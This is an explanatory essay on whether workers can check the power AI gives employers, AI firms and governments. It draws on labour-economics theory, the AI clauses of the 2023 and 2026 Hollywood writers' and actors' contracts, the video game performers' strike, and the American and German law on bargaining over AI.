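# Can workers check the power that AI gives to employers, AI companies and governments?

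## What does it mean for workers to act as a check on AI?

Two groups of workers try to influence AI. Some hold jobs that AI changes, such as screenwriters whose studios could draft scripts with a language model, or call-centre agents whose calls are all scored by software. Others build the systems, including researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies (the companies that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and the lower-paid workers who label data and screen content for them. People in both groups have gone on strike, signed petitions, formed unions and resigned in protest. They have put pressure on employers who bring AI into the workplace, AI companies deciding what to release, and governments buying AI for military use.

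People were asking whether workers can restrain organisations like these long before AI. Economists and sociologists worked out most of the theory while studying steel mills, car plants and grocery chains.

### Countervailing power

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that powerful companies were restrained by customers, suppliers and workers who organised until they were strong enough to bargain. He called this countervailing power. Economists had long expected competition to restrain powerful firms, because a mill that underpaid its workers would lose them to another mill. But by the middle of the twentieth century, a handful of companies dominated many American industries and had largely stopped competing on price.

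*The Essential Galbraith* (Galbraith, 2001) reprints his chapter on countervailing power. Its boldest claim is that this power arises by itself in response to the power of dominant firms: "The first begets the second." A dominant firm gives the people it deals with a reason to defend themselves, and its unusually large profits give them something to win a share of. Galbraith thought the labour market showed this most clearly. In the early 1920s, American steelworkers still worked a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. He credited the steelworkers' union less to its organisers than to the steel companies, whose power had made it necessary. He observed that strong unions tended to face strong corporations, while farming, with its many small employers, had no significant union.

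The main objection is that countervailing power often fails to arise. In Galbraith's own example, the steel companies were giants for decades before they faced a durable union, and that union came only after Congress had passed a law protecting the right to organise. Catherine Fisk (2021), in *The Once and Future Countervailing Power of Labor*, emphasises the role of that law, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. In the ten years after the Supreme Court upheld it, union membership rose from 5.8 million to 14.6 million, or from 17.9 to 31.8 per cent of employment outside farming. War production also made labour scarce in those years, so the Act does not explain all of the growth. Fisk's second case, which is relevant to Galbraith's point about farms, concerns farm workers, whom the 1935 Act excluded. When Hawaii gave them the right to organise, membership there soared. Hawaii's plantations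 were already powerful employers, so the workers had the incentive Galbraith described all along, but it took a change in the law for them to act on it.

Countervailing power can also decline. The share of American workers who belong to a union fell from 20.9 per cent in 1980 to 11.9 per cent in 2000, according to *The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018), and it is hard to argue that corporate power fell by a similar proportion. Galbraith conceded that countervailing power needs a minimum capacity to organise, and that even the strongest union loses ground when demand is weak. His argument still supports a narrower claim about incentives, that a powerful employer gives its workers a reason to organise and something worth winning. Campaigners use the term in roughly this sense today. For example, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining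 to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, calls for countervailing power against employers who deploy AI.

Even when countervailing power does arise, it may not protect the public. Laura Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, considers manufacturers who band together against a monopoly supplier. Once both sides are strong, they can do better by charging the public a high price and splitting the proceeds than by fighting each other. Her argument is aimed at mergers and alliances between companies, and she treats unions separately, as an exemption from competition law that society chose to make because it put workers' living standards first. Still, the worry carries over to AI, because workers who are strong enough to protect their own interests may not protect anyone else's. Galbraith himself said that unions could share in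 the gains from a corporation's market power, and a workforce that holds shares in an AI company may want the company to sell a product that harms outsiders.

### Leaving, speaking up, and the power behind both

An engineer who objects to what an employer is doing can resign, or can stay and argue. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), calls these responses exit and voice. Hirschman applied both terms to any organisation in decline, so a customer who switches brands exits and a citizen who writes to a minister uses voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to choose voice, because those attached to an organisation will argue for longer before they leave.

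Easy exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could easily leave. But the people who mind most are often the first to leave, and those who remain may mind less. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company on principle makes a public point but loses the chance to influence decisions from inside.

Many workers cannot afford to leave their jobs. Richard Freeman and James Medoff argued in *The Two Faces of Unionism* (1979) that unions matter because they give workers a collective voice when leaving individually is not a real option. David Lewin objected that Freeman and Medoff had borrowed Hirschman's vocabulary of exit and voice but left out power, which any complete account of conflict at work must include. He has a point, since even a suggestion box gives workers a voice, but it gives them no power over their employer.

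Erik Olin Wright's *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000) separates two sources of workers' power. Workers have structural power when their place in the economy makes them hard to replace or a stoppage costly. Associational power comes from organising together, in a union, a works council or a political party. Wright traced structural power either to a tight labour market or to a group's strategic position in a key industry, and Beverly Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) named these two forms marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are scarce and they can easily find another job. They have workplace bargaining power when their stoppage halts much more than their own work, as when a few workers on an assembly line can idle the whole plant. The leading researchers at a frontier AI company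 have plenty of marketplace bargaining power. A data labeller whom an agency can replace tomorrow has very little of either kind, and has to rely on organising with many others.

Schmalz and colleagues describe how employers respond by moving production elsewhere or by reorganising it, for example through automation, so that no small group of workers can stop it.

Later scholars, many of them German, added institutional power, which is leverage that workers have secured in law or in a contract. Workers usually win it as a concession when they are strong in one of the other ways, and it can outlast that strength. A union whose membership has halved can still enforce a clause it won at its peak. Schmalz and colleagues call institutional power a double-edged sword because the rules that grant workers rights also limit what they may do. American law, for example, protects collective bargaining,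 in which a union and an employer negotiate terms for a whole group of workers. But a federal labour board decides what counts as an appropriate bargaining unit, the group for whom the union negotiates. Fisk notes that the board typically picks a single site of a single company, even where workers would do better to organise a whole industry. In 2019 the same board ruled that Walmart could fire employees who had taken a few days off to attend its shareholders' meeting, on the ground that the law did not protect intermittent strikes. That ruling is relevant to staff planning a one-day walkout over an AI contract.

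### Why people who agree still do not act

Even if every worker in a firm wants the same thing, they may not act together to get it, as the economist Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone will enjoy a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each person does better by leaving the effort to others, which is known as the free-rider problem.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive to stay out of a strike can be. Suppose a thousand workers are considering a strike that would cost each of them $1,000 in lost pay and, if it succeeds, bring each of them $5,000. As a group, they would give up $1 million for a chance to gain $5 million. But one worker's joining might raise the chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, which adds $5 to that worker's expected gain. A worker guided only by narrow self-interest would not give up $1,000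 for that.

Unions try to solve this problem by collecting dues and, where the law allows, negotiating contracts that require everyone they cover to contribute, so that nobody gets the benefits free. They also build strike funds. If the fund in the example replaced $800 of each striker's lost pay, the cost to each striker would fall to $200. That is still far more than $5, which suggests that money alone does not keep workers on strike, and that loyalty to colleagues and the awkwardness of crossing a picket line matter a great deal.

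A conditional pledge helps with a related problem, the fear of acting alone. Each person promises to act only if enough others do, for example to strike if 70 per cent vote for it or to sign a letter once 500 colleagues have signed. Nobody then risks being the only person managers can identify and dismiss. Pledges work less well against free riding itself, because a worker who expects 600 colleagues to sign can still leave it to them.

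Olson's argument is a reason to expect AI workers to fight harder over their own jobs than over everyone's safety. When workers strike for higher pay, they and their colleagues get the rise. If they force a company to delay a dangerous model, everyone benefits, but only the staff lose pay and damage their careers. People acting purely out of self-interest would rarely do this. Some people do act on conscience, though, and small groups organise more easily than large ones, so a research team of thirty might still act.

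### Measuring bargaining power

How much leverage is enough? Neil Chamberlain, an American labour economist writing in the 1950s, proposed a definition that turns the question into a sum:

workers' bargaining power = employer's cost of refusing their terms ÷ employer's cost of accepting them

When the ratio is above one, refusing costs the employer more than agreeing, and it should settle. Below one, it should hold out.

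Suppose a film studio loses $10 million for each week that its writers are on strike, and its managers expect the strike to last 20 weeks. The writers want limits on the studio's use of AI that would cost it $120 million. Refusing would cost 10 × 20 = $200 million. The ratio of the cost of refusing to the cost of accepting is 200/120, or about 1.7, so the studio should settle.

The calculation assumes that the writers would give up after 20 weeks and return without their AI terms. If they won in week 20 instead, the studio would have lost $200 million and would then have to pay the $120 million as well. The managers' decision therefore depends on how long they think the writers can last. The break-even point is 12 weeks. If managers expect the strike to collapse in week 10, the ratio drops to 100/120, about 0.8, and they should wait it out. A strike fund helps the writers by making managers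 expect a longer strike, and it may do this even if it never pays out any money.

Real managers have to guess these figures, and they also weigh things that are hard to measure, such as control over their own business or the precedent that a concession would set for the next union. A studio might therefore refuse at 1.7. Accepting can also do employers less harm than managers fear. Wright argued that employers do best when workers are thoroughly disorganised and do worse as workers gain strength, but only up to some threshold. Beyond it, further strength begins to help employers, partly because people with secure jobs accept new technology more readily. He offered this as a theoretical model and did not test it systematically.

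### What workers ask for, and what counts as success

The ratio also shows why the content of workers' demands matters so much. Some demands concern pay and job terms, such as severance, retraining or a fee when a studio reuses an actor's voice. Others concern how an employer uses AI on people, such as whether software may discipline a driver without a human decision. The most ambitious concern what a company builds or sells, such as whether it takes a weapons contract or releases a model that staff think is too dangerous. People subject to AI mostly press for better terms and limits on its use. Demands about the product come mainly from people who build it, though for data labellers, who also build it, pay is more pressing.

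Each step up tends to raise the employer's cost of accepting. If the writers' strike still cost the studio $200 million but aimed to stop it from launching a product worth $2 billion, the ratio of the studio's cost of refusing to its cost of accepting would fall from 1.7 to 0.1. Workers who want a say over the product therefore need a threat much bigger than a few months of lost output, or an ally, such as a regulator or a large customer, that can raise the employer's cost of refusing.

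Publicity is a poor guide to whether workers' action has worked, since a petition with thousands of names can leave a company's plans unchanged. It is better to ask whether the action changed a decision, whether anyone could enforce the change, and whether the change lasted once the dispute was over, the organisers had moved on and the market had turned. The first is hard to establish because a company may drop a project it no longer wanted and let the protesters take the credit, so what it was planning beforehand matters as much as what it announced afterwards. A contract clause that a union can take to an arbitrator passes the second test, while a set of principles that the company can rewrite on its own does not. A protest that passes only the first test may still have delayed a project by a year, though how much that matters depends on the case.

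## What did Hollywood's strikes win over AI, and has it held?

In 2023 two Hollywood unions went on strike partly over AI. Both won contract clauses on AI and can take disputes over them to an arbitrator. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a pair of allied unions for film and television writers, struck for 148 days from 2 May. SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 actors, stunt performers, singers and others, struck for 118 days from 14 July. The strikes overlapped for more than ten weeks. Both unions were negotiating with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the big studios and for streaming companies such as Netflix and Amazon.

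Both strikes were about more than AI. Writers also wanted guaranteed staffing on television series, and both unions wanted higher residuals, the payments that writers and performers receive when a company shows their work again. These other demands make it harder to say what either union gave up to get its AI terms.

### What the unions wanted and what the studios offered

ChatGPT had been public for about five months when the writers' contract ran out. Many writers expected AI to reduce their pay before it took their jobs. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that they feared studios would generate drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less than writing an original script. Some feared they would not be hired at all. Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the union's bargaining committee, thought studios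 might decide before the next negotiation in 2026 that they did not need writers.

The guild asked for a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using it as source material, and training it on scripts covered by the contract. According to the WGA's status sheet from the eve of the strike (WGA, 2023), the studios rejected all of this and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology.

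The studios' public position was less dismissive. The AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), from the first week of the strike, described AI as a hard question that needed much more discussion. It also correctly pointed out that the existing contract defined a writer as a person, so AI material could not earn a writing credit. But this did not address the writers' main worry, which was that a studio could leave the software uncredited and still pay the human only for a rewrite.

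SAG-AFTRA asked for informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a digital replica (a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness) or used AI to change a performance substantially. The union's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) alleged that, in reply, the studios wanted to scan background performers, pay them for half a day and then use their likenesses forever without consent. Fortune (2023) reported that outraged actors spread this description widely on social media. The AMPTP called the claim false. It said its proposal let a company use a background actor's replica only in the film for which it had hired that actor, and required consent and a further payment for any other use.

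The union's own document suggests that its charge may be overstated. Its item-by-item chart of proposals and replies records only that the studios "failed to address many vital concerns". In a later statement, the AMPTP said its offer had included written consent before a studio made a replica, fresh consent and pay for each later use, and the same rules for background actors as for principals. If that account is right, the studios had conceded the principle of consent and pay early on, and the strike secured the details and whatever protections the offer had left out. The AMPTP's list doesn't mention synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not copied from any particular person.

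### Why stopping production gave leverage

The AMPTP (2023), which bargains for the studios, acknowledged the actors' leverage on the day SAG-AFTRA called its strike, when it said that "studios cannot operate without the performers". Without a cast, the director and camera crew cannot film, and the rented sound stage sits unused. A writers' strike takes longer to stop production. Late-night comedy shows went off the air at once because they need new jokes every day, but studios could keep filming finished scripts until the actors struck in July. The actors' strike order also covered publicity, so stars stopped attending premieres and giving interviews.

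The studios also could not use AI to outlast the 2023 strikes, because no AI system could write and perform a season of television that people would pay to watch. The unions had much more leverage than they would have had if they had waited until AI could replace their members.

SAG-AFTRA put uneven pressure on its opponents by signing interim agreements with producers who accepted its terms, so some filming went on while the largest companies stood idle. The employers were also divided, because the AMPTP bargains as one body for companies with quite different businesses. In a letter on day 130 of its strike, the WGA (2023) told members that the AMPTP had made just one proposal since May, but that individual executives could already see a path to a deal. A union has good reason to tell tired strikers that the other side is weakening, so the letter is weak evidence by itself, but the guild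 did have a deal within three weeks. The AMPTP had meanwhile tried to put pressure on the guild's negotiators by releasing its latest offer to the public on 22 August, where ordinary members could read it (AMPTP, 2023).

The writers' demands were small relative to the size of the companies. The WGA (2023) estimated in August that its proposals would cost Disney $72 million a year, or 0.088 per cent of its revenue, and Netflix $65 million, or 0.206 per cent. Warner Bros. Discovery told investors in September that the two strikes would cut its adjusted earnings for 2023 by $300 million to $500 million. On those figures, refusing the demands looks much more expensive for the studios than accepting them. One reason they still held out for months is that a studio spends less when production stops, and Warner raised its cash flow forecast in the same announcement. Another is that other Hollywood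 unions would ask for whatever the writers got.

Strikers lost months of pay, and so did crew members who had no vote on either strike. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that film and sound recording lost 17,000 jobs in August 2023, which it attributed to strike activity. Some writers and actors worked too little to keep their health insurance, so both unions negotiated temporary extensions.

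The writers won about half of the money they had asked for. According to the comparison that the WGA (2023) published when it settled, its opening demands were worth $429 million a year, the studios' offer before the strike $86 million and the final deal $233 million, so the strike closed about 43 per cent of the gap. The AMPTP disputed the union's figures, and valued its opening offer on minimum pay alone at $97 million a year, compared with the union's $41 million. The actors' union valued its own deal at $1.014 billion over the life of the contract, but on basic wages SAG-AFTRA (2023) only got the studios to increase the first-year rise from 5 per cent to 7 per cent. The studios had already offered the later rises of 4 and 3.5 per cent before the strike.

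None of these sums gives a separate value for the AI terms. The studios may have found those terms easier to accept than other demands. In a statement during the writers' strike, the AMPTP said the sides were close on AI but complained that the guild would not change its position on mandatory staffing.

### What the writers' clauses do

Article 72 of the writers' contract contains their AI terms. Suppose a studio has a language model write a thriller screenplay, dislikes the dialogue and hires a writer to fix it.

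Under the Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay draft must tell the writer that it came from AI. The studio must then disregard the draft for most purposes. Pay and credit depend on "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar writing, which only a person can produce. The AI draft also does not count as "assigned material", the material a studio gives a writer to work from, which would make the job a rewrite. The studio therefore has to pay the writer as the screenplay's first author. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains the rule to members with almost the same example.

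The same reasoning applies to credit. When a writer adapts a novel, the novel is source material and the writer shares credit with it. One writer told LAist that AI output "does not stand on its own" as a book does, so there is no credit to share. The writer of the thriller can also keep separated rights, Hollywood's term for entitlements, such as payments for sequels, that belong to whoever originates a story.

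A studio might save money by calling a first draft a rewrite. The 2023 deal set a minimum of $100,000 for the story and script of a streaming film with a budget of $30 million or more. In 2026 the guild won a new, higher minimum for rewriting an entire screenplay from page one, which is $57,500 for a high-budget feature. The rates come from different schedules and different years, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the money at stake.

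A studio cannot require the writer in the example, or anyone else, to use ChatGPT or a similar program. A writer who wants to use one needs the studio's consent, and the studio may refuse, for instance because AI material could weaken its copyright in the film. *Business Musings* (2023), a blog on the business of writing, gives the wording of these rules and stresses how much that copyright is worth to a studio.

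The clauses also leave gaps. The rule covers only AI material that nobody has previously published or exploited, so a company that published an AI-written novel and then hired someone to adapt it might argue that the novel was ordinary source material. Disclosure depends on the studio knowing that material is AI-generated and being honest about it. An executive who pastes three pages of a chatbot's notes into an email may not think of them as AI-generated material, and the writer who receives them may never find out.

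The largest gap is that studios may still use AI to write scripts. The guild had originally asked for a ban on this, but it settled for a rule about pay and credit. The studio in the example may generate as many thrillers as it wants, as long as it doesn't pay a human writer less for having done so. That removes most of the incentive to use AI as a cheap first writer, but it does nothing for a writer whom the studio never hires.

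For that reason the staffing rules may protect more jobs than Article 72 does. Before the strike, the studios had refused to make a counter-offer on staffing. Under the final deal, a series with seven to twelve episodes needs at least five writers, and one with thirteen or more needs at least six. A studio cannot use AI to cut its writing staff below that minimum, but it can avoid the minimum by employing a single writer for the whole season. That exception looks more tempting the more a single writer can get done.

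The two sides did not settle whether studios may use writers' scripts to train AI. The guild reserved the right to argue that this breaks the contract or the law, and the studios conceded nothing. The studios had initially offered an annual meeting about AI. Under the final agreement, each company must meet the guild twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how the company uses AI.

### What the actors' clauses do, and who objected

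SAG-AFTRA's 2023 terms require separate consent for making a digital replica of a performer and for using it. A producer must give at least 48 hours' notice before scanning a performer. Using the replica requires informed consent and, in most cases, payment, including residuals if the performer would have earned them by doing the work in person. A studio that scans an actor for a crowd in one film therefore needs new consent to use the scan in the sequel. Studios also cannot use replicas to avoid hiring background performers. Digitally changing a real performance requires consent too, except for the ordinary fixes that editors have always made. The terms also cover performers who have died.

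The contract's rules on synthetic performers were much weaker. A producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain, but did not have to reach an agreement.

Some actors thought the union had conceded the most important issue. Justine Bateman, an actor and filmmaker who had advised SAG-AFTRA on AI, argued that by setting terms for synthetic performers, the contract allowed studios to replace people with them. Critics also doubted that consent would mean much, because a studio could make it a condition of the job. A star can strike out the clause and still get the part, but an unknown actor who refuses will probably lose it to someone who signs. The protection is therefore weakest for actors with little bargaining power, who need it most.

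A fair reply to Bateman is that before 2023 nothing in the contract stopped a studio from using synthetic performers, and the union had little prospect of banning something studios had barely tried. The duty to notify at least means the union learns when a studio uses them. Neither side could show in 2023 which view was right, and the 2026 negotiations were largely about this clause.

SAG-AFTRA's national board approved the deal by 86 to 14 per cent, and members ratified it in December by 78.33 per cent on a turnout of 38.15 per cent. About 30 per cent of eligible members therefore voted yes and 8 per cent voted no. The result is an imperfect measure of support for the AI terms. The union had warned members that the studios might withdraw some concessions if they rejected the deal, so a member who disliked the AI terms but needed work had good reason to vote yes. The writers had ratified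 their own deal in October with 99 per cent in favour.

### The video game strike

The film and television deal did not cover video games, where SAG-AFTRA has a separate contract with companies such as Activision and Electronic Arts. Video game performers went on strike on 26 July 2024, with AI as the main unresolved issue, and the union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025. It lasted nearly eleven months, almost three times as long as the 2023 actors' strike.

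The game companies had offered consent and pay for some replicas. The union objected that the offer left out many movement performers, who wear motion-capture suits and whose walking, falling and fighting animate a character with someone else's face. Under those terms, a company could have treated their work as data rather than a performance. The 2023 language did not settle the matter because film had no exact parallel.

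A strike also hurts a game company less. Games take years to make, performers work on them for a small part of that time, and programmers and artists could carry on without them. An exemption in the old contract also let union performers keep working on many titles already in production. The performers had strong associational power but rather little structural power, so the strike lasted about as long as one would expect.

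The settlement required consent and disclosure when companies use replicas, and it let performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. Pay rose immediately by about 15 per cent. Members approved the deal in July 2025 with 95 per cent in favour. The union had already won consent requirements in one industry, but it took eleven months to win them in this one.

### Has anyone enforced the clauses?

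There is little public evidence on whether the AI terms have held. A writer who believes a studio has broken Article 72 can report it to the guild, which can file a grievance and take it to an arbitrator. Such cases usually stay private unless one side has a reason to publicise them.

The best-known formal complaint over AI concerned a video game, and the union took it to a federal agency instead of an arbitrator. In May 2025, while the strike was still on, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board against a subsidiary of Epic Games, which had used AI to voice Darth Vader in *Fortnite*. The estate of James Earl Jones, the original voice, had agreed to this. The union complained that the company had replaced work its members do without giving the union notice or a chance to bargain. The estate's consent did not settle the claim of other performers who might have done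 the job.

The WGA's list of its recent actions on AI, current to mid-November 2026, consists of court briefs, letters, endorsements of bills and replies to government consultations. The list covers policy work, so the absence of grievances from it proves little. The guild does ask members to tell it if a company asks them to use AI or gives them AI material. It also advises them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, because it considers a transcript free written work. The studios may be complying, or breaches may be going unnoticed, which would not be surprising when the rule relies on studios to report on themselves. Without published cases it is hard to tell which, and so hard to judge claims that the 2023 clauses have "worked".

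The guild has complained most loudly about AI training, where its contract gave it the least power. In December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, urging them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work. The guild's magazine, Written By, repeated the appeal in 2025, urging the studios to "come off the sidelines". The studios generally own the copyright in the scripts. A union can bind only the companies it bargains with, and the AI developers never signed the writers' contract. When one of them trains on a film script, the guild can only lobby the studios or support other people's lawsuits. In October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI.

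### The 2026 contracts

Both contracts came up for renewal in 2026, and both unions settled without a strike. The writers reached a tentative agreement in less than a month (Ulaby, 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The actors negotiated for five weeks from February, paused while the studios dealt with the writers, and finished on 2 May. Both new contracts run for four years instead of the usual three.

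By then there was less work. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 per cent fewer than in the season before. The strike caused part of that fall by stopping work for nearly five months, but the decline continued after it ended, as streaming companies cut back after spending heavily to win subscribers. Little of the decline can be blamed on AI, but it weakened writers' position in bargaining over AI. Writers who have been short of work for two years can't easily afford to strike, and a studio that is already making fewer shows loses less when they do, much as Galbraith's point about weak demand would predict.

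The contraction also drained the writers' health fund. Employers contribute a percentage of what writers earn, so fewer jobs meant less income for the fund, while the cost of the plan was rising by 13 per cent a year. In its summary of the deal, the WGA calls the fund a key focus of the negotiations. The companies agreed to put in a projected $280 million of new money over four years. To help fund the plan, writers accepted higher premiums, a stricter earnings test for coverage and an increase in the limit on out-of-pocket costs from $1,000 to $2,500 a person. Minimum pay rises by only 1.5 per cent in the first year, compared with 5 per cent in 2023.

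A union can credibly threaten to strike over only a limited number of issues, and in 2026 an insolvent health plan was a more immediate threat to most writers than a language model. But the guild didn't necessarily trade AI protections for health insurance, since nobody outside the negotiations knows what the studios would have conceded on AI if the health fund had been financially sound.

#### Notice for writers

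The writers kept everything in Article 72 and gained one new paragraph on training. The A.V. Club found the deal "fairly light" on AI and judged that it would make licensing scripts for training only slightly more onerous, and the contract text supports this. Under the memorandum of agreement signed by the WGA (2026), a studio that grants a licence to train AI on writers' work must notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, meet to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The guild cannot block the licence, and the studio does not have to pay writers anything.

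The duty to notify is also narrow. It applies only if the studio licenses the material for payment to a company outside its corporate group, and only if the AI system is commercially available to the public and intended to create new outputs. A studio owes no notice under this provision if it trains a model in-house or commissions a private model for its own use, which is how Lionsgate described its 2024 deal with the AI company Runway to train a model on its film and television library. The provision also sets no deadline, so the guild may learn of a licence after the studio has signed it.

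The contract also leaves unclear what a studio has to license before the duty applies. The guild's summary refers to scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the contract mentions only "literary material", and the guild acknowledges in the summary that the contract's language controls. A developer of video models wants finished films far more than screenplays. If a studio licensed its films and argued that it had licensed no literary material, an arbitrator would have to decide whether a film contains its script for this purpose. The guild would have a decent argument, but its position would be safer if the contract also mentioned produced projects.

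Notice still helps the guild bargain, because it cannot ask for a share of licensing income it does not know about. If one large licence were disclosed in 2027, the guild would have a concrete figure to bargain over in 2030. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, also sees the deal as a step towards transparency and monitoring. The deal falls well short of the ban on training that the guild sought in 2023. Members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38 per cent in favour, according to the WGA (2026). About 8,500 members voted in 2023.

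#### A price on synthetic performers

The actors made more headway on AI. A synthetic "actress" called Tilly Norwood had drawn wide attention in 2025, which made a clause about such characters seem less hypothetical. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a levy, soon nicknamed the Tilly tax, under which a producer who used a synthetic performer would pay into a union fund whatever a human would have earned in the role. Two studio sources quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* said this was a nonstarter, because the studios were not yet using synthetic performers and dislike writing rules for a technology before it is in use.

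The studios agreed to keep using union performers "overwhelmingly", and not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer adds that value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica. If the producer argues that a stunt is too dangerous for a person, the union can ask why a replica of a real stunt performer, who would have to consent and be paid, would not do instead. If bargaining fails, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human would have earned.

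The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, presents this as an advantage, because a company that cannot predict how an arbitrator will rule has a reason to be careful. He also expects the process to take about a month, a delay that costs a production money if it has already booked a stage.

The strength of this deterrent depends on the arbitrators. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a human actor would earn $60,000 for a role and a synthetic performer costs $10,000 to produce, so the producer saves $50,000 by using the synthetic. If the producer sees a 50 per cent chance that an arbitrator will award $120,000, the expected damages are $60,000 and the swap is not worth making. If the chance is only 25 per cent, the expected damages fall to $30,000 and the producer comes out $20,000 ahead. Under the levy, the producer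 would have paid the $60,000 every time, on top of the cost of the synthetic, and so would always have lost money on the swap.

So the first few arbitration awards will matter a great deal. If arbitrators demand strong proof that a synthetic performer adds value, and award heavy damages, the clause could come close to a ban. If one accepts that never tiring or being able to speak forty languages counts as added value, studios will be able to copy that argument. Either way, the clause as TheWrap describes it gives the union a claim for money and some delay, but no veto. It is still much stronger than the 2023 rule, under which a producer only had to give notice and bargain.

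Members approved the contract by 91.42 per cent on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The share of votes in favour was higher than in 2023, but only about 18 per cent of eligible members voted yes, down from 30. The share voting no fell even more sharply, from about 8 per cent to under 2. Many of those who didn't vote may have been content, or at least relieved not to be on strike. The vote is poor evidence of enthusiasm, but it suggests that the revolt over synthetic performers had faded.

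#### Keeping the power to strike

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes two smaller changes in the actors' deal that deserve more attention than they got. Producers now need an "articulable business reason" to scan a performer, which makes it harder to build up a stock of replicas just in case. They also may not use a performer's replica to replace that performer during a strike. The actors had leverage in 2023 because nothing could be filmed without them. A studio with a full library of scans, and the right to use them, could have kept some productions going.

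It is uncertain how well this would hold in a strike. When SAG-AFTRA's previous contract ended in 2023, its arbitration clause lapsed, and the union told members that it could not arbitrate claims that arose afterwards unless producers separately agreed. If the same thing happened again, the union might have to enforce its rules on replicas and synthetic performers through the labour board or the courts, which are slower than arbitration, when studios had the most reason to break those rules. As TheWrap describes it, the ban on replacing strikers covers replicas of real performers but not synthetic performers.

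Neither union is likely to test this soon. The writers' contract runs until 1 May 2030 and the actors' until that summer. Until then, the unions will have to deal with new uses of AI mainly through the meetings, notices and arbitration their contracts already provide for.

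## What can unions in other workplaces make employers do about AI?

The Hollywood unions bargain for most of the people in their trades and can stop production across an industry. Few other American workers can do that, so what the rest get from their employers on AI depends heavily on what the law requires employers to discuss.

### What American employers have to bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires a unionised employer to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. The employer may refuse to discuss any other subject, and the union may not hold up a contract by insisting on one. Two Supreme Court cases did the most to settle which business decisions count as working conditions.

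In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer dismissed its maintenance workers and hired a contractor to do the same work in the same plant. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, because it had only swapped one group of workers for another to save on labour costs. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labour-saving machinery.

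The Court took up Stewart's idea in *First National Maintenance* (1981). A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff it employed there. The Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over the decision to end that part of its business, but did have to bargain over the effects on staff, such as severance pay. Under the Court's test, an employer must bargain over a business decision that eliminates jobs only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, the Court declined to say how this test applied to automation.

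That leaves the law on replacing staff with AI unsettled. Suppose an insurer wants to replace half of its call-centre agents with a chatbot. The union would cite *Fibreboard*, since the chatbot would handle the same calls and the aim is to cut labour costs. The insurer would reply that it is investing in machinery. If the insurer is right, the union can bargain over severance and retraining but not over whether to use the chatbot. Unions have a stronger case on software that monitors workers, because it changes their working conditions directly. In 1997 the federal labour board held that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras.

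Even when the duty applies, an employer only has to negotiate in good faith. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally impose its last offer.

Harvard's position in recent contract talks shows how little the law alone guarantees unions. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejected a union's proposed article on AI and reserved the university's right to use AI "in its sole discretion". The university offered to discuss concerns in a committee, and to bargain over AI's effects on working conditions to the extent the Act requires. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats these terms almost word for word. A union that accepted them would withdraw its own proposal and receive little beyond what the law already gave it.

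### What German works councils can block

German employees can elect a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the rule covers a lot of ordinary office software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

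If an American employer wants to use a program that scores every call a call-center agent handles, it can do so once talks with the union have reached a deadlock, unless a contract forbids it. A German employer with a works council first needs approval from the council or the conciliation board.

Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has also had a right to an outside expert, paid by the employer. Before then, councils first had to show that they needed an expert. The council and the employer still have to agree on the expert and the fee.

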